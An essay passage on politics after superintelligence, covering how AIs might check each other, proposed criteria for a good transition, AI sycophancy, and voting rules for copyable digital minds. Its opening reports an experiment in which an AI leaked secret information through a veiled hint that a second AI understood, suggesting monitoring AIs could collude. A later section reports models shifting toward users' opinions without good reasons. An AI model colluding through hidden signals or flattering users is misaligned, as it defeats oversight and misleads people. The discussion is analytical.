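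The proposal works only while every participant is small compared with all the others combined. Computers and physical infrastructure would also have to be secure, or participants could take what they wanted without permission. Many AIs would not necessarily keep one another in check, either. The chapter describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep the information secret. When asked about investing in the company, the AI remarked on clouds gathering on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the hint, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice. AIs that were supposed to watch each other could use similar hints to conspire.

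Foresight Institute expects people to keep trading with AIs that are better at everything, since each side can still specialize in what it does relatively well. But people can find work and still not earn enough to live on. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that if anyone can copy a digital worker, wages may fall to the cost of running one, which could be too little to feed a human.

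The chapter also praises systems in which people never have to agree on any one thing. Such systems suit a market, where one customer's choice of shoes does not change anyone else's, but they do not help two groups decide whether to settle or preserve the same region, because either choice binds both groups.

### Criteria for a society that has not chosen its destination

Some writers have tried to give advice that people could follow whichever view is right. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, someone who sees little reason to help poor foreigners today should see more reason when it costs almost nothing. By their estimate, 5% of world output could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year if output grew to between 50 and 75 times its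 level when they wrote, or about six doublings.

Their criteria fall into four groups, including efficiency, allocation and population. Under efficiency, they want AI to arrive soon enough to benefit people alive today, but safely and without chaos. Under allocation, they want everyone exposed to the risk to share in the gains, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They also want society to satisfy any widely acceptable value that can be satisfied with a tiny fraction of its resources. Under population, they want to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds and to control how fast those minds multiply.

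On process, they want decisions that are wise, technically informed and fast. They also worry about a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would then no longer show that a deal was fair, so they suggest each person might need an AI guardian to approve such deals.

These criteria can conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want a wide distribution of power, partly because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. But they also want someone to be able to impose drastic measures, possibly including a singleton, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. They give no rule for who decides when such measures are needed.

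In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill also proposes postponing the choice of a destination for society. A "viatopia" is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful before she knows what she wants to do. He rejects utopianism because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also rejects solving one urgent problem at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once.

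MacAskill's provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. People would reflect on their values and come to accept better arguments over time, and a wide range of futures would stay possible. A believer in convergence could treat this society as the last stage of politics, while a sceptic could be content to live in it indefinitely. They would disagree about who decides which arguments are better, and about when society has reflected enough to make a permanent choice. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, which rules out some futures to preserve others.

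According to David Duvenaud, an AI researcher who helped organize a July 2025 workshop on the subject, nobody has yet turned such criteria into a convincing plan. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said he had still seen no especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected once AI matches people in general ability.

### AI systems that keep disagreement visible

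If people are going to keep disagreeing, the AI systems they consult should not hide the disagreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that current systems often hide it. Developers train these systems partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. A system may then support assisted dying when talking to someone who favours it and oppose it when talking to someone who doesn't. Its answers represent both opinions on average, but neither person hears the other side's argument.

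Vishwarupe and colleagues want a system discussing values to admit that its view is one of several reasonable ones and to point out where the user's view conflicts with others. It should change its position only when it has heard a new fact or argument, not because the user is annoyed. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 cases) and GPT-4o (100 cases), both models shifted towards the user's opinion but scored poorly on whether they had good reasons for doing so. The sample is too small to conclude much about AI systems in general, and both companies have since released newer models.

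Somebody has to judge which reasons for changing a position are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that people will disagree about that too. For example, a believer may regard a verse of scripture as a good reason while a grader marks it as mere insistence.

Leibo and colleagues would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, and would have several authorities govern these systems instead of one. This would not settle disputes between communities, such as their example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple could each have an AI adapted to their values, but a court would still have to decide whether the baker may refuse.

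### Votes for minds that can be copied

Suppose the citizens of a democracy are digital minds, and they vote 6 million to 4 million to settle an empty region. Before the next election, each of the 4 million who want to preserve the region makes one copy of itself, with the same memories and opinions. Their side now wins 8 million to 6 million without persuading anyone.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a trilemma in which a democracy must deny equal votes to some people, restrict the creation of new people, or accept that voting power will go to whoever is willing and able to pay for copies. If it accepts the third option, the settlers can copy themselves too and win by 12 million to 8 million. Both sides will then keep paying for more copies until one runs out of money, and anyone too poor to buy copies will lose influence.

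Counting only the originals would restore the 6–4 result, but it would deny a vote to 4 million of the 14 million citizens, who think and feel as the voters do. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Under that principle, denying the copies a vote would be hard to justify. In their later paper, they add that beings with equal status may sometimes deserve different treatment. For example, a state might limit the political power of copies that somebody had mass-produced illegally. This would discourage the crime, but it would also disadvantage the copies, who did not commit it.

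The state could instead restrict copying and give every mind that legally exists a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept such a limit on human births. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they argue, any society with a welfare system would limit the number of babies. It might issue permits or require parents to deposit enough money for the child's needs. But officials who issued permits for copying could favour their own side. The state would also have to search private computers for illegal copies, perhaps with an AI inspector whose memory would be erased except for whether it had found a crime.

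A third possibility is to make creators share their vote with their copies. Each of the 8 million preservers then has half a vote, so the settlers win by 6 million votes to 4 million and nobody gains votes by copying themselves. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues describe, parents would also split their votes with biological children. Someone with five siblings would have less of a vote than an only child, through no choice of his own. The rule would also preserve each family's present share of power permanently.

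Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run faster. If the preservers can afford to run their 8 million minds only at half speed, they have 4 million votes and lose. If they can afford full speed, they win. They could also get 8 million votes without copies, by running the original 4 million minds twice as fast.

| Rule | Votes to settle | Votes to preserve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
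| Every mind has a vote | 6 million | 8 million | The side that buys more copies wins |
| Only originals vote | 6 million | 4 million | 4 million citizens have no vote |
| The state forbids the copies | 6 million | 4 million | Officials control who may exist |
| Copies share their creator's vote | 6 million | 4 million | People are born with unequal votes |
| Votes depend on speed, copies at half speed | 6 million | 4 million | Faster minds have more votes |
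| Votes depend on speed, copies at full speed | 6 million | 8 million | Richer minds can buy votes |

Sharing votes seems the least bad of these rules, because it removes the reason to make copies for political ends without denying anyone a vote or requiring a permit to exist. But all the rules assume that we can count people. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman for trying to adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world in which the concepts behind them may not survive. A digital mind might run as a thousand copies for an afternoon and keep only one by the evening, so the number of voters would depend on when the vote was held, and perhaps on one's theory of personal identity.

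Copying would not matter if everyone wanted the same thing, as someone who expects people's ends to converge can point out. But the designers of a decider could not rely on that convergence beforehand. If they told the machine to satisfy as many people as possible, it would settle the region before the copying and preserve it afterward. They would have to choose a rule for counting people before they switched it on, and they would face the same options as the legislature.

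A constitution has to contain its rule on copies' votes before the copying starts, since copies with full votes could repeal it. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change would help only briefly. The preservers would have 8 of 14 million votes (57%) with one copy each, and 12 of 18 million, exactly two-thirds, with two.

Biological humans might care less about losing elections if they were sure of a good life. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit, or 99.99% to the digital minds and the rest to humans. They think the third would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because total resources would be so large.

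The humans would then depend on a vast majority to keep its promise. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to keep it, but ask whether it is right to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. They suggest considering how we would judge parents who did this to a child.

### When in doubt, keep the institutions

One could argue for keeping political institutions because nobody knows whether politics will end. If everybody comes to agree, keeping a parliament will waste money but do no harm. If people still disagree after parliaments, courts and rights of appeal are gone, they may have no way to get them back from whoever is in charge.

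The argument can hold even for someone who is fairly sure that politics will end. Suppose that person puts the chance at 90% and counts the harm of keeping needless institutions as 1. Keeping them has an expected harm of 0.9. Abolishing them has an expected harm of a tenth of whatever harm follows if people turn out to need them. Keeping them is better if that harm is more than 9. At 99% confidence, the harm would have to be more than 99, which is still plausible if abolishing them could lead to permanent tyranny.

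However, the calculation assumes that institutions have only small drawbacks, and some have larger ones. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than states now negotiate treaties, because major events might unfold unusually fast during the transition to superintelligence. Suppose ten powers each have a veto over emergency measures and each is 95% likely to approve a good one. If they decide independently, all ten will approve it only about 60% of the time. In the eighteenth century, a rule that let any member of Poland's parliament block its business helped to paralyse the country while its neighbours prepared to divide it up.

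Entrenched rights can also protect the wrong people. The US Constitution, which the Foresight Institute uses as its model, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. A constitution enforced by treaty bots could preserve a mistake like that forever. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that remove people's wish to reverse them.

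These objections apply much more to vetoes and permanent guarantees than to elections, courts or a free press, which help people notice and correct mistakes. Emergency powers could have an expiry date, as they did in Rome, and MacAskill proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" in *Better Futures*. But a minority may want some of its rights to be permanent because it expects to lose the vote on renewing them.
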